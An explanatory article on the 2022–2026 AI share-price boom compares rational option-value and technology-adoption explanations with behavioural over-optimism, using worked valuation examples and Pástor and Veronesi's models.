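# Rational and behavioural explanations of the AI investment boom, and how a correction would unfold under each

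## The rise in AI share prices and the two explanations for it

Between 2022 and October 2026 the share prices of companies that build, run or supply artificial intelligence rose much faster than the rest of the stock market, and economists disagree about why. In *The AI boom*, published on 17 August 2026, five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) observed that US share prices were close to their historical peak relative to company earnings, and that the share price of the chip designer Nvidia had risen about 20-fold since 2022 (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They offered a rational and a behavioural explanation for such a rise, and argued that a correction, meaning a fall in prices after a boom, follows under either one.

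The rational explanation starts from extreme uncertainty about how productive AI will be. An investor who buys shares in an early AI company can lose only the purchase price, while the possible gains have no clear upper limit. This asymmetry makes the shares worth more, and the ECB economists call the extra worth "option value". On this explanation, Nvidia's share price rose because investors thought it might become the next Google.

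Prices may still fall later, even if the technology succeeds. While AI remains a small-scale experiment, its failure would hurt a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many others. Once the whole economy depends on AI, its failure would hurt nearly everything they own. Investors then demand a higher return for holding shares, so they pay less for the same profits. Wider adoption also raises profits, which pushes prices up. Drawing on models by the financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, Andersson and colleagues judge that the demand for a higher return has tended to have the larger effect in past technological revolutions.

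In the behavioural explanation, overconfident and over-optimistic investors bid AI share prices above what the companies are worth. When their confidence fades, prices drop, possibly further than in the rational case.

The claim that both explanations imply a correction is somewhat stronger than the argument supports. The ECB economists allow for a case in which profits grow fast enough to outweigh the higher return that investors demand. They also say that nobody can tell in advance how far along the path the market is, and that valuations could end up well above today's even after a correction. The rational explanation therefore implies only that a fall is likely, not when it will start or how high prices will be by then.

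### What a share is worth

Both explanations compare a share's price with its fundamental value, which is the value today of all the cash the share will pay its owner, discounted for time and risk. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, an asset that pays $109 in a year and then nothing has a fundamental value of $100.

Part of the discount rate is the return an investor could earn without taking risk. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5.3 per cent on 6 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The rest, 3.7 percentage points in this example, is the risk premium, the extra return for bearing risk.

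Only some risks earn a premium. Idiosyncratic risk affects one firm or sector, and an investor can remove it by holding many different assets. Someone with 100 equal holdings loses 1 per cent if one of them goes bankrupt. Systematic risk affects the whole economy at once. If a recession cuts every share price by 20 per cent, a share portfolio loses 20 per cent of its value, however many shares it contains.

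Beta measures how much a share tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1 per cent, so a share with a beta of 1.3 tends to fall 13 per cent when the market falls 10 per cent. In the textbook model, the risk premium rises in proportion to beta. If the average share earns a premium of 3.7 points, a share with a beta of 1.3 has to offer about 4.8 points.

For a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate, all of this fits into one formula:

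**price = next dividend / (r − g)**

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth rate of the dividend. Suppose the next dividend is $1, r is 9 per cent and g is 5 per cent. The first dividend, a year away, is worth 92 cents today. The second, $1.05 in two years, is worth 88 cents, and each later one is worth about 4 per cent less than the one before. The endless series adds up to $25. (If g were as high as r the payments would never shrink and the sum would have no limit, so the formula needs r to exceed g.)

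The prices below are all for the same share, whose next dividend is $1. The last column assumes the company earns $2 a share.

| Discount rate (r) | Growth rate (g) | Price | Price-to-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | $25 | 12.5 |
| 9% | 7% | $50 | 25 |
| 10% | 7% | $33 | 17 |
| 10% | 8% | $50 | 25 |

Two extra percentage points of growth double the price. Raising the discount rate by one point then cuts the price by a third, even though investors expect the same dividends. At the slower growth rate of 5 per cent, the same rise in r would have cut the price by a fifth, from $25 to $20. Shares that owe their value to fast growth, as AI shares do, are therefore the most sensitive to the discount rate. The last row shows the case that the ECB economists allow for, in which faster growth makes up for the higher premium. No company grows at one rate for ever, so the formula is a better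 guide to how prices respond to these changes than to what Nvidia is worth.

The discount rate can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to AI's own risk or to overconfidence. Writing for the International Monetary Fund, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that higher government bond yields could push up discount rates and depress AI valuations. They trace the rise in yields mainly to energy prices, worries about public finances and, in some countries, unexpectedly strong growth. A fall in AI shares after a jump in bond yields would be weak evidence for either explanation.

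A valuation ratio divides a company's share price by a measure of the business, such as earnings per share. A company with a share price of $25, earnings of $2 per share and book value of $10 per share has a price-to-earnings ratio of 12.5 and a market-to-book ratio of 2.5. A ratio rises when expected growth rises, when the discount rate falls, or when buyers overpay, and an investor cannot tell from the ratio alone which of these has happened.

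### The size of the boom

The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, closed at a record 7,819 on 6 October 2026. Nvidia's market value that day was close to $6 trillion.

How expensive shares were depends on which earnings their price is compared with. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. It stood at 41 on 1 October, according to *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang 2025, updated October 2026). At that level, $100 of shares corresponds to about $2.40 of average yearly earnings. The forward ratio, which uses the earnings analysts expect over the next 12 months, was 19.0 in mid-October, almost the same as its ten-year average, and Nvidia's was about 18. A year earlier, the median AI share had traded at 31 times expected earnings, according to figures in the Bank of England's *All chips in!*.

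The forward price-earnings ratio is lower than CAPE because it uses forecast earnings rather than a ten-year average of past earnings. Analysts expected S&P 500 earnings for the third quarter of 2026 to be 30.6 per cent higher than a year before, and those of technology companies to be 66.5 per cent higher, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). When earnings grow that fast, the ten-year average lags far behind them, so CAPE looks alarming even while the forward ratio looks ordinary, though the forward ratio will look ordinary only as long as the forecasts hold.

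It also looks less ordinary against a longer history. According to the US Federal Reserve's stability report of November 2026, summarised for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the S&P 500's price-to-earnings ratio was above its historical median, even though rising forecasts had lowered the forward ratio over the year. The Fed's estimate of the extra return that investors require on shares over riskless bonds was near the bottom of its historical range. This could mean that investors saw little risk or that they were paying too much.

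The boom was concentrated in relatively few companies. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by value in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Since the index accounts for about half the value of the world's listed shares, they made up roughly a quarter of the global total. In October 2025 the five largest members already made up close to 30 per cent of the index, more than at any time in 50 years, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025). On the day in October 2026 when the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy US index, closed at a record high, 182 of its stocks hit their lowest price in a year and only 61 hit their highest.

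Enthusiasm for AI cannot be the whole explanation of high US share prices, because other shares were expensive too. The Bank of England compares the earnings yield on shares (the inverse of CAPE) with the yield on government bonds. By that measure the S&P 500 looked nearly as expensive as in the dot-com years, and without the 30 most AI-related stocks it still looked about as expensive as at any time since 2007. Chip shares also started falling early, so the boom had no single peak. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 97 per cent between the start of 2026 and late June, but by 19 October it was about 24 per cent below its June high, while the S&P 500 was still up for the year. The wider autumn sell-off came amid what the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes as "repeated swings" in expectations of AI companies' earnings.

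Spending rose along with share prices. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $411 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025. In July 2026 they expected to spend between $720 billion and $745 billion that year, about 78 per cent more at the midpoint. Meta's planned spending equalled at least 65 per cent of its 2025 revenue. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's logistics. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar figure from Goldman Sachs, which used a model of supply to estimate AI-related spending at about $765 billion for 2026.

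### Two meanings of "bubble"

Most economic theorists define a bubble as a price above fundamental value. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger used the word for a rapid, unsustainable rise in price that eventually ends in a collapse, which is close to its everyday meaning. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues for distinguishing the two, because either can occur without the other.

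The price of the share in the table above rises from $25 to $50 as growth prospects improve, then falls to $33 as the discount rate rises. This is a boom and a bust, yet the price equals fundamental value at each step. Conversely, a share worth $50 might trade at $60 for years without crashing.

The rational explanation also predicts a fall in prices, so a fall alone cannot show which explanation is right. Anyone who mixes up the two meanings will wrongly treat it as proof that investors had been foolish. A long rise does not show whether prices are sound either, and steep rises do not reliably end in a crash. The Chicago Fed article cites a study by Greenwood and colleagues of 40 booms in US industries between 1928 and 2012, all of which saw prices at least double in two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40 per cent or more within the next two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising,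 by 46 per cent on average over the same period.

The theorists' definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe fundamental value. With a discount rate of 9 per cent, an analyst who expects growth of 7 per cent finds the $50 share fairly priced, while one who expects 5 per cent concludes that half the price is bubble. Wang and Chen connect this to the economist Eugene Fama's argument that any test of whether a price is right also tests the model used to calculate the right price. A share may look overpriced because it is, or because the model left out some of its growth prospects or misjudged its risk.

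Rational investors do not guarantee a fair price either. *Why Bubbles Occur* reviews some models in which fully rational investors knowingly hold an overpriced share, because they cannot tell whether others have noticed the overpricing and hope to sell to someone who has not. The ECB economists' rational explanation is therefore narrower than its name suggests, because it also requires the price to match fundamental value.

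### Optimistic pricing and excessive building

Much of the public argument about an "AI bubble" concerns data centres rather than shares. Landoni and Wang argue that the claim that investors price AI too optimistically and the claim that companies build too much need separate evidence. A company can build wisely while its shares are too expensive to give buyers a good return, or waste money on data centres while its shares are cheap. Landoni and Wang even find it plausible that investors value the big technology companies highly despite doubts about their AI spending, rather than because of that spending.

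They make their own rough calculation of the yearly revenue needed to justify spending $732.5 billion, the midpoint of the 2026 guidance. Under the investor Harris Kupperman's assumptions (equipment that lasts ten years, a gross margin of 25 per cent and a 20 per cent return on capital), the required revenue is about $879 billion. It is about $261 billion using figures from Boston Consulting Group, which estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $42.1 billion and needs $15 billion of revenue a year. Both calculations overstate the requirement because they treat all of the spending as AI infrastructure. But the results differ more than threefold, which shows how much informed people can disagree about whether the building makes sense, even without considering share prices.

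Shortages of electricity, equipment and permits may also limit how much companies can overbuild. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in early October that demand for computing still exceeded supply, though she has a commercial interest in saying so.

The two claims are hardest to separate for chip designers, because their sales are other companies' capital spending. Data centres brought in $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. If its customers have built too much and cut back, Nvidia's earnings will miss the forecasts that made its shares look moderately priced. Investors who paid 18 times forecast earnings will have paid 36 times actual earnings if those earnings are half the forecast.

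## Why uncertainty about growth raises a share's price

A share is worth more when the company's growth rate is uncertain than when the company is sure to grow at the average of the possible rates. The rational explanation of the AI boom starts from this result, which follows from the formula price = next dividend / (r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. As g gets closer to r, each further percentage point of growth adds more to the price, so growth above the average raises the price by more than an equal shortfall lowers it.

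The table shows a share with a next dividend of $1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent. Where there are two possible growth rates, they are equally likely, and average growth is 5 per cent in every row.

| Possible growth rates | Price at each rate | Price today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | $20 | $20 |
| 4% or 6% | $16.67 or $25 | $20.83 |
| 2% or 8% | $12.50 or $50 | $31.25 |
| 1% or 9% | $11.11 or $100 | $55.56 |

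A curve of this shape is called convex. The prices in the last column are calculated assuming that uncertainty doesn't affect the discount rate, which is reasonable while the risk is idiosyncratic. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* applies the same arithmetic to AI shares and shows how sharply such prices can move. In the last row, cutting the chance of 9 per cent growth from 50 to 40 per cent lowers the price by 16 per cent, to $46.67.

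When investors in the third row learn the true growth rate, the price moves from $31.25 to either $12.50 or $50, a change of 60 per cent either way. If they learn only that growth will be 4 or 6 per cent, the price falls by a third to $20.83, even though they still expect growth of 5 per cent on average.

A fall of this kind is only one possible path. If growth rates of 1, 4, 6 and 9 per cent are equally likely, the share is worth $38.19. News that rules out 1 and 9 per cent lowers the price to $20.83, and news that rules out 4 and 6 per cent raises it to $55.56. The two kinds of news are equally likely and move the price by the same amount, so investors expect no change on average. Convexity can explain why a price is high and why it might fall a long way, but it gives no reason to expect a fall. The ECB economists' prediction of a correction also depends on the risk changing from idiosyncratic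 to systematic.

Limited liability adds a second asymmetry, because shareholders do not owe a failed company's remaining debts. Ignoring discounting, if a company owes $40 and its assets will certainly be worth $100, its shares are worth $60. If the assets are equally likely to be worth $20 or $180, the shares will be worth either nothing or $140, an average of $70. The extra $10 comes from the lenders, who lose $20 half the time and will charge more interest if they anticipate the risk.

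*AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds* (Beltratti and Bezzecchi, 2026) describes a share as an option on the company's possible outcomes, which gains value as AI widens the range of those outcomes. This differs from the resale option, which is the chance to sell to someone more optimistic. Andersson and colleagues emphasise the limit on losses, but a company as profitable as Nvidia is far from bankruptcy, so most of its option value, if it has any, must come from convexity.

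### Young companies and the dot-com peak

The argument comes from Pástor and Veronesi's *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2002), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2003. They use book value instead of dividends because many young companies pay no dividends. In their example, $1 million that grows by 10 per cent a year becomes $2.59 million after ten years. If growth is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent a year, the result is $1.63 million or $4.05 million, an average of $2.84 million.

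Investors learn about a company as it builds a record, so its market-to-book ratio should decline with age. Shareholders need not lose money, because book value can grow to catch up with the price. In US data for 1963 to 2000, Pástor and Veronesi found that a typical one-year-old company was valued over 5 per cent higher than an otherwise identical two-year-old. Among companies that paid no dividends, the gap between one-year-olds and five-year-olds was almost 27 per cent.

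The same pattern could arise if investors are too optimistic about young companies at first. Those who bought their shares would then earn poor returns. Pástor and Veronesi found that the link between age and valuation remained when they controlled for later returns, which suggests that over-optimism does not fully explain it.

Other economists had argued that internet companies would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2006), Pástor and Veronesi replied that this argument treats growth as known. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, a price of 50 times the next dividend requires growth of 18 per cent if growth is known. If growth is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, average growth of about 13 per cent is enough.

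That example is less impressive than it looks, because it includes growth rates that no company could sustain for ever. The rates are spread evenly from about 6 per cent to just under 20 per cent, and at the highest rate the formula values the share at more than 7,000 times its dividend. For their main test, Pástor and Veronesi therefore built a model in which competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits, after 20 years on average for the Nasdaq as a whole. They reached the same conclusions when they excluded the most extreme beliefs.

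The table shows their results for 10 March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked. They assume that investors required a premium of 3 per cent a year on ordinary shares and expected Nasdaq companies to be 3 percentage points a year more profitable than others. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of beliefs about that profit advantage, and volatility measures how much returns vary over a year.

| Uncertainty (points a year) | Market-to-book ratio | Volatility |
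|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.87 | 24.5% |
| 3 | 7.41 | 40.4% |
| 3.38 | 8.55 | 46.7% |
| Actual Nasdaq | 8.55 | 41.5% in March 2000, 47.0% on average in 2000 |

Without uncertainty, the model explains little more than half the price and about half the volatility. With uncertainty of 3.38 points, it matches the price and comes close to the volatility. That much uncertainty also implies beliefs that were optimistic but not absurd. Investors would have given the Nasdaq a 1 per cent chance of earning an average return on book value above 25 per cent a year for 20 years. Drug companies had earned about that much for 45 years, though Pástor and Veronesi admit that a single industry can do this more easily than a whole index.

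The model did less well for some individual companies. Reasonable uncertainty could account for the prices of Microsoft, Intel and Dell even if investors expected only ordinary profitability, but it could account for those of Amazon and Priceline only if shareholders expected very high profits. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices can be explained without irrationality, not that investors in the late 1990s were fully rational.

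Uncertainty about growth adds most to a share's price when the discount rate is low. In the example at the start of this section, growth of either 2 or 8 per cent makes the share worth 56 per cent more than certain growth of 5 per cent. Raising the discount rate to 12 per cent would reduce that gain to 22 per cent. The argument is therefore more relevant to 2026, when the Federal Reserve's estimate of the premium on shares was near the bottom of its historical range.

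### How uncertain the gains from AI are

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. According to Oninvest's *Goldman Sachs*, the bank expects AI to raise US labour productivity by 15 per cent over ten years, or about 1.4 points a year. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, reports a wide range of estimates with a median of about 0.5 points a year. That figure is for total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, so the two are not strictly comparable. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which AI improves so suddenly that it displaces the typical investor's labour income.

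Recent data do little to narrow the range. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a measure of US productivity that adjusts for how hard companies work their staff and equipment. It grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026. But as Aldasoro and colleagues point out, gains from a new technology may build gradually, so a large effect could still follow a slow start.

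Shareholders care about profits, and estimates of the profits from AI are skewed upward, as the rational explanation requires. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Goldman Sachs put the present value of the income from AI for US companies at $8 trillion, with plausible estimates from $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The top of that range is $11 trillion above the central estimate, while the bottom is only $3 trillion below it. An investor who gave all three figures equal weight would value the income at about $10.7 trillion, a third more than the central estimate.

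Share prices have risen by much more than that. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) estimates that AI-related companies gained about $27 trillion in market value between November 2022 and July 2026, while a central estimate of AI income had risen to $9 trillion. No weighted average of the 2025 estimates could reach $27 trillion, because all of them are lower.

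Part of the gap has explanations other than overpricing. Some of the $27 trillion reflects businesses other than AI, especially at the big cloud companies, and values above the 2025 range were always possible. The Goldman analysts, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, think the two figures can still be reconciled, but only with increasingly optimistic assumptions. The most credible of these is that AI companies will keep an unusually large share of the gains. Investors who believe this are predicting the average outcome, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify that prediction.

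### The growth that AI share prices require

Another approach is to work backwards from the price of one company. In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, asks how much revenue Nvidia would need to justify its market value. In his slides, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, he calculates that Nvidia, worth $4.3 trillion in late 2025, would need about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of about 26 per cent a year for five years. He considered this plausible but not probable, because competition was likely to reduce both growth and profit margins.

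Both the price and the revenue have since risen. Scaling his figure to the October 2026 value of $6 trillion gives a requirement of roughly $820 billion, about two and a half times Nvidia's annualised revenue from the first quarter of its 2027 financial year.

J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *How much productivity is needed to justify the AI trade?* calculates the profits Nvidia would need if its value, about $5 trillion at the time, grew by 5 per cent a year until 2036 and its shares then traded at 20 times earnings. Nvidia would have to earn about $430 billion, just under 8 per cent of the total US corporate profits that the Congressional Budget Office projects for that year. Since the Second World War, no company's share of US corporate profits has exceeded the 5 to 6 per cent that ExxonMobil reached in 2008.

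US labour productivity would have to grow by more than 5 per cent a year to bring Nvidia's share below 5 per cent. That pace would be unprecedented, and the official projection is 1.75 per cent. If we instead assume that Nvidia's shares will trade at 30 times earnings in 2036, about 3 per cent a year is enough, roughly the pace of the internet boom. The growth required therefore depends heavily on the price-earnings multiple, which is debatable.

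Pástor and Veronesi's reply to the dot-com sceptics applies here too, since both calculations treat growth as known. But uncertainty has only a small effect over five years. Suppose Nvidia's revenue is equally likely to grow by 6 or by 38 per cent a year. Average growth is then 22 per cent, and expected revenue after five years is about the same as with certain growth of 26 per cent. Even such a wide spread lowers the required average growth by only 4 points, because growth has little time to compound. Uncertainty lowers it much more if investors think exceptional growth could last for 15 or 20 years, as in the Nasdaq model.

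### Whether a price can be evidence of uncertainty

Pástor and Veronesi chose the level of uncertainty that made their model reproduce the Nasdaq's price, so the price cannot also confirm that level. Volatility provides a second check, but a weak one, because they could adjust both expected profitability and uncertainty to match price and volatility. Several combinations worked, with profit advantages of 2, 3 and 4 points. Overconfident investors who disagree and trade heavily can also make prices volatile.

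Better evidence of uncertainty comes from outside share prices. Pástor and Veronesi note that in the late 1990s profits varied unusually widely across Nasdaq companies, and that technology companies went public unusually young. For AI, estimates of the effect on productivity vary widely, which is evidence that investors face a wide range of outcomes. But that spread is hard to convert into a range for Nvidia's growth, so it cannot show that Nvidia's share price is right.

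*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) finds that Nasdaq companies' profitability fell sharply as their share prices collapsed at the end of the dot-com boom. Investors were therefore learning that the companies were doing badly, not just becoming surer of what they already expected. They could have been rational but unlucky, or too optimistic from the start, so the collapse does not show which explanation is right.

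### Giant companies and the market as a whole

Nvidia's shares do not seem to have much option value. They traded at 23 times earnings in December 2025, according to Axios' *Everything is coming up roses for the AI trade* (2025), which contrasts this with 140 times for Cisco, the network-equipment maker that was a star of the dot-com boom. Ordinary growth can justify a ratio of 23, or the lower ratio of October 2026, if the earnings last.

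Uncertainty about whether current profits will last does not raise a share's price. If the next dividend is equally likely to be $0.50 or $1.50, and growth is 5 per cent in either case, the share in the first table is still worth $20. Convexity raises the price only when the uncertainty is about lasting growth. Wilson and Chang warn that the investment boom itself generates much of the profit behind current share prices, and they see a growing risk of an "earnings bubble". If they are right, the main uncertainty about Nvidia is how much of its present profit is temporary, and the option-value argument does little to explain its share price.

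The argument can apply to very large companies, since the Nasdaq model could account for Microsoft's value when it was worth $516 billion. But size limits how much further a company can grow. A start-up can grow a hundredfold without noticeably affecting the national accounts, while the size of the economy would soon constrain Nvidia. The ECB economists describe Nvidia's potential gains as hard to bound, which fits only if AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

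The convexity argument applies more naturally to young, unprofitable companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 about 40 per cent of the companies in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, had no earnings or made losses, and that their shares had outperformed those of the profitable companies that year. Most of these unprofitable companies were in technology. Convexity and over-optimism would both lead to high prices for such shares, so one good year is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

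Private AI companies have the shortest records, but their published valuations need to be adjusted down. Venture investors usually buy shares with contractual protections that ordinary shares lack. As a result, according to *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026), headline valuations are on average about 48 per cent above the fair value of ordinary shares.

The prices of competing companies also have to make sense in total. Suppose three companies compete for a market that will make the winner worth $300 billion and the others worthless. If each has a one-in-three chance of winning, each is worth $100 billion. If each company's shareholders believe its chance is one in two, they will value it at $150 billion. Each of those prices looks plausible on its own, but they can't all be right, because they total $450 billion and the winner will be worth only $300 billion.

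Damodaran calls this the "big market delusion" and argued in late 2025 that it applied to the developers of large language models. His conclusion depends on how large the market will become, which is uncertain. Still, an index can have option value only from uncertainty about the total size of the market, because uncertainty about which firms will win it cancels out across the index.

### How much of the gain shareholders will keep

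AI could transform the economy and still disappoint the people who own AI shares. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption would add $20 trillion to the US economy, of which $8 trillion, or 40 per cent, would go to companies as capital income, according to eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says*. Those companies may not be the ones investors now favour. Goldman Sachs pointed out that in railways and telecommunications, latecomers often bought assets cheaply and earned better returns than the pioneers.

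Competition further weakens the option-value argument because it reduces profits most when they are high. High profits attract rivals, who cut prices and pass the gains on to customers. If competition reduces the 8 per cent growth in the first table to 6 per cent and leaves the 2 per cent case unchanged, the share is worth $18.75 instead of $31.25, which is less than the $20 it would be worth with certain growth of 5 per cent. AI can also destroy existing profits, as shareholders in software companies feared during a sell-off in February 2026.

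The risk that workers lose their wages to AI could raise AI share prices. *Hedging the Singularity* examines what happens if AI takes over the typical investor's work while AI companies prosper. AI shares would then pay off just when investors lost their wages, so the shares would act as insurance. Investors would accept a lower return on them and so pay more for them, even without expecting higher profits.

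## Why share prices may fall when the technology succeeds

A new technology's success can lower the share prices of the companies that pioneered it, because widespread use turns the technology's risk from idiosyncratic into systematic and investors then demand a higher return. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) modelled this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, and the ECB economists' rational explanation of a correction is based on their model.

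The model explains why share prices fall, which convexity alone does not, but only for technologies that the economy goes on to adopt. In 2025 the paper won the Ross Prize, an award for research in financial economics. FARFE, the foundation that awards the prize, wrote in its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* that the same boom-and-bust pattern may be emerging again in AI shares.

### A large old economy and a tiny new one

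The model has a single investor, who represents everyone and cares only about total wealth after 30 years. Almost all of that wealth comes from the "old economy", whose capital produces about 12 per cent of its own value each year. After one year a new technology appears. If the old economy adopts it, average productivity will change by an unknown amount, ψ (psi). A ψ of 4 percentage points, for example, would raise productivity from about 12 to 16 per cent a year. At first the investor thinks a gain and a loss are equally likely, and the standard deviation of ψ is 4 percentage points.

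The investor tests the technology by setting up a "new economy", a group of companies so small that their results have no noticeable effect on total wealth. This trial is better than discarding the technology, because it costs nothing in the model and might show that the technology works well. It is also better than adopting the technology immediately, which would add risk without any expected gain.

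The investor learns about ψ from the new companies' profits. High profits suggest the technology is productive, but they may also reflect luck, so the investor revises the estimate gradually. In the main version of the model, eight years of results reduce the standard deviation only from 4 points to about 3.5.

The investor then decides whether the old economy should adopt the technology. Adoption is irreversible and uses up 10 per cent of the old economy's capital. It is worthwhile if

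**ψ̂ ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A₂ + ½(γ − 1)A₂σ̂²**

Here ψ̂ is the investor's best estimate of ψ, and σ̂ is the standard deviation that remains. The conversion cost κ is 0.1, and the investor's risk aversion γ is 4. A₂ measures how long the gain has to build up. It is about 18.2 years, less than the 21 years that remain after the decision, because productivity takes time to reach its new average.

The investor adopts the technology only if its estimated gain reaches almost 4 points a year, with about 0.6 points needed to recover the conversion cost and about 3.3 to compensate for the extra risk. Eight years of noisy results rarely move the estimate that far, so most technologies stay small.

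### How good news raises the discount rate

Good results from the new economy lead investors to expect higher profits from it, which pushes its share prices up. Good results also make adoption more likely, which raises the discount rate and pushes prices down.

An example shows why adoption affects the discount rate. Suppose a share is equally likely to pay $150, if the technology works well, or $50, if it works badly, and the riskless interest rate is zero, as in the model. While the technology is small, the investor's wealth is the same in both cases, so the share is worth $100.

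After adoption, the investor's wealth also depends on the technology. Suppose the investor will have $120,000 if the technology works well and $80,000 if it works badly. With a γ of 4, an extra dollar is worth about five times as much to the investor in the bad case, because (120/80)⁴ is about 5. The $50 payment therefore counts about five times as heavily as the $150 payment, and the share is worth about $66. Its expected payment is still $100, so the investor earns an average return of about 50 per cent for bearing the risk.

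Wider adoption raises the return investors require on AI shares only if the technology's success makes the typical shareholder richer. This is the reverse of the insurance argument, in which AI shares pay off just when investors lose their wages. If AI enriched its owners but made most shareholders poorer overall, wider adoption could lower the required return.

Good news raises the chance of adoption only a little at first, and much more later. With Pástor and Veronesi's parameters, two years before the decision, an estimated gain of 2 points implies about a 2 per cent chance of adoption, a gain of 3 points implies 17 per cent, and a gain of 4 points implies 56 per cent. Early in a technological revolution, higher expected profits therefore tend to affect share prices more than the higher discount rate does, but this tends to reverse near the end.

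The market-to-book ratios of old-economy shares also decline slowly throughout, because the possibility of adoption raises their discount rate straight away, while their profits will improve only if adoption happens. New-economy shares fall further near the end because their beta also rises.

### The price with and without adoption

Pástor and Veronesi derive the market-to-book ratio (M/B) of a new-economy company at the time of the decision:

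**Without adoption: M/B = exp[C + A₁ρ + A₂ψ̂ + ½A₂²σ̂²]**

**With adoption: M/B = exp[C + A₁ρ + A₂ψ̂ + ½A₂²(1 − 2γ)σ̂²]**

exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and ρ is the company's current profitability. C and A₁ are the same in both formulas. The company already uses the technology, so adoption by everyone else does not change its expected profits.

The two exponents differ only in their last term, by γA₂²σ̂². Without adoption, that term is positive because uncertainty about growth raises the price through convexity. With adoption, the factor (1 − 2γ) is −7 when γ is 4, so the same uncertainty lowers the price.

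Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining uncertainty σ̂ is 0.02, or 2 percentage points a year. The gap is then 4 × 18.2² × 0.02², or about 0.53. Since exp(−0.53) is about 0.59, the share is worth about 41 per cent less with adoption than without it.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of uncertainty. It assumes that the share would be worth $100 if investors knew ψ exactly.

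| Remaining uncertainty (points a year) | Price without adoption | Price with adoption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| 1 | $102 | $89 | 12% |
| 2 | $107 | $63 | 41% |
| 3.5 | $122 | $24 | 80% |

The effect grows quickly because the formula squares the uncertainty. The last row uses roughly the uncertainty that remains in the main version of the model, where the difference is twice as large as in the illustration. These percentages compare two outcomes on the day of the decision. They don't forecast a fall from the peak, because share prices start to reflect adoption as soon as investors think it possible.

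The investor in the model chooses adoption even though it lowers the value of their own shares. They want wealth at the end of the 30 years, and adoption raises expected wealth by enough to justify the risk. Share prices fall because future profits become riskier.

Real companies decide separately, and their managers may care about the share price. Pástor and Veronesi therefore also model competing firms that each maximise their own market value. These firms adopt the technology together because it works better when others use it too, and each ignores the risk its decision adds to the economy. But this version matches the original only if the benefit of using the same technology as everyone else is exactly the right size, which is about 4.4 percentage points a year with the main parameters. That is a lot to assume, since it is more than a third of the old economy's ordinary productivity.

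The main model also lets shareholders keep all the gains for the full 30 years, which is unrealistic if competition passes them on to workers and customers. *Technical Appendix to Accompany Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2008) adds a version in which the extra profits eventually go to workers. Adoption still raises the discount rate, because wages are part of the economy's total wealth and also depend on the technology. The boom and bust is milder with the same parameters, but plausible changes to them make it larger again.

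### What happens in the simulations

Pástor and Veronesi simulated their economy 50,000 times, and adoption followed in about 2 per cent of the runs, or roughly 1,000. On average across those runs, the new economy's market-to-book ratio rose and then fell by 2.9 over five years. (The 2.9 is a change in the ratio itself. A company valued at 5 times book value would drop to 2.1 times.)

The size and speed of the fall in the ratio varied a lot between revolutions. The ratio fell by more than 7.8 in 5 per cent of them. The fall took less than 2.6 years in 10 per cent and less than 1.7 years in 5 per cent. The new economy's beta fell slightly in the first half of an average revolution, then doubled from 0.75 to 1.5. Runs without adoption had no boom, and the ratio drifted down a little as investors learned about the technology.

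When Pástor and Veronesi doubled the initial uncertainty about ψ, the technology's productivity gain, to a standard deviation of 8 points, new-economy shares started out more expensive and then fell further. This happened because uncertainty raises the price while the risk is idiosyncratic but lowers it once the risk becomes systematic.

Deciding on adoption after six years instead of eight has a similar effect. Investors have less time to learn, so more uncertainty remains and the estimated gain has to be higher to justify adoption. The estimate has to climb further in less time, which makes the boom steeper. More uncertainty then becomes systematic, so prices fall further. In the six-year version, the new economy's market value rises fivefold on average and then halves.

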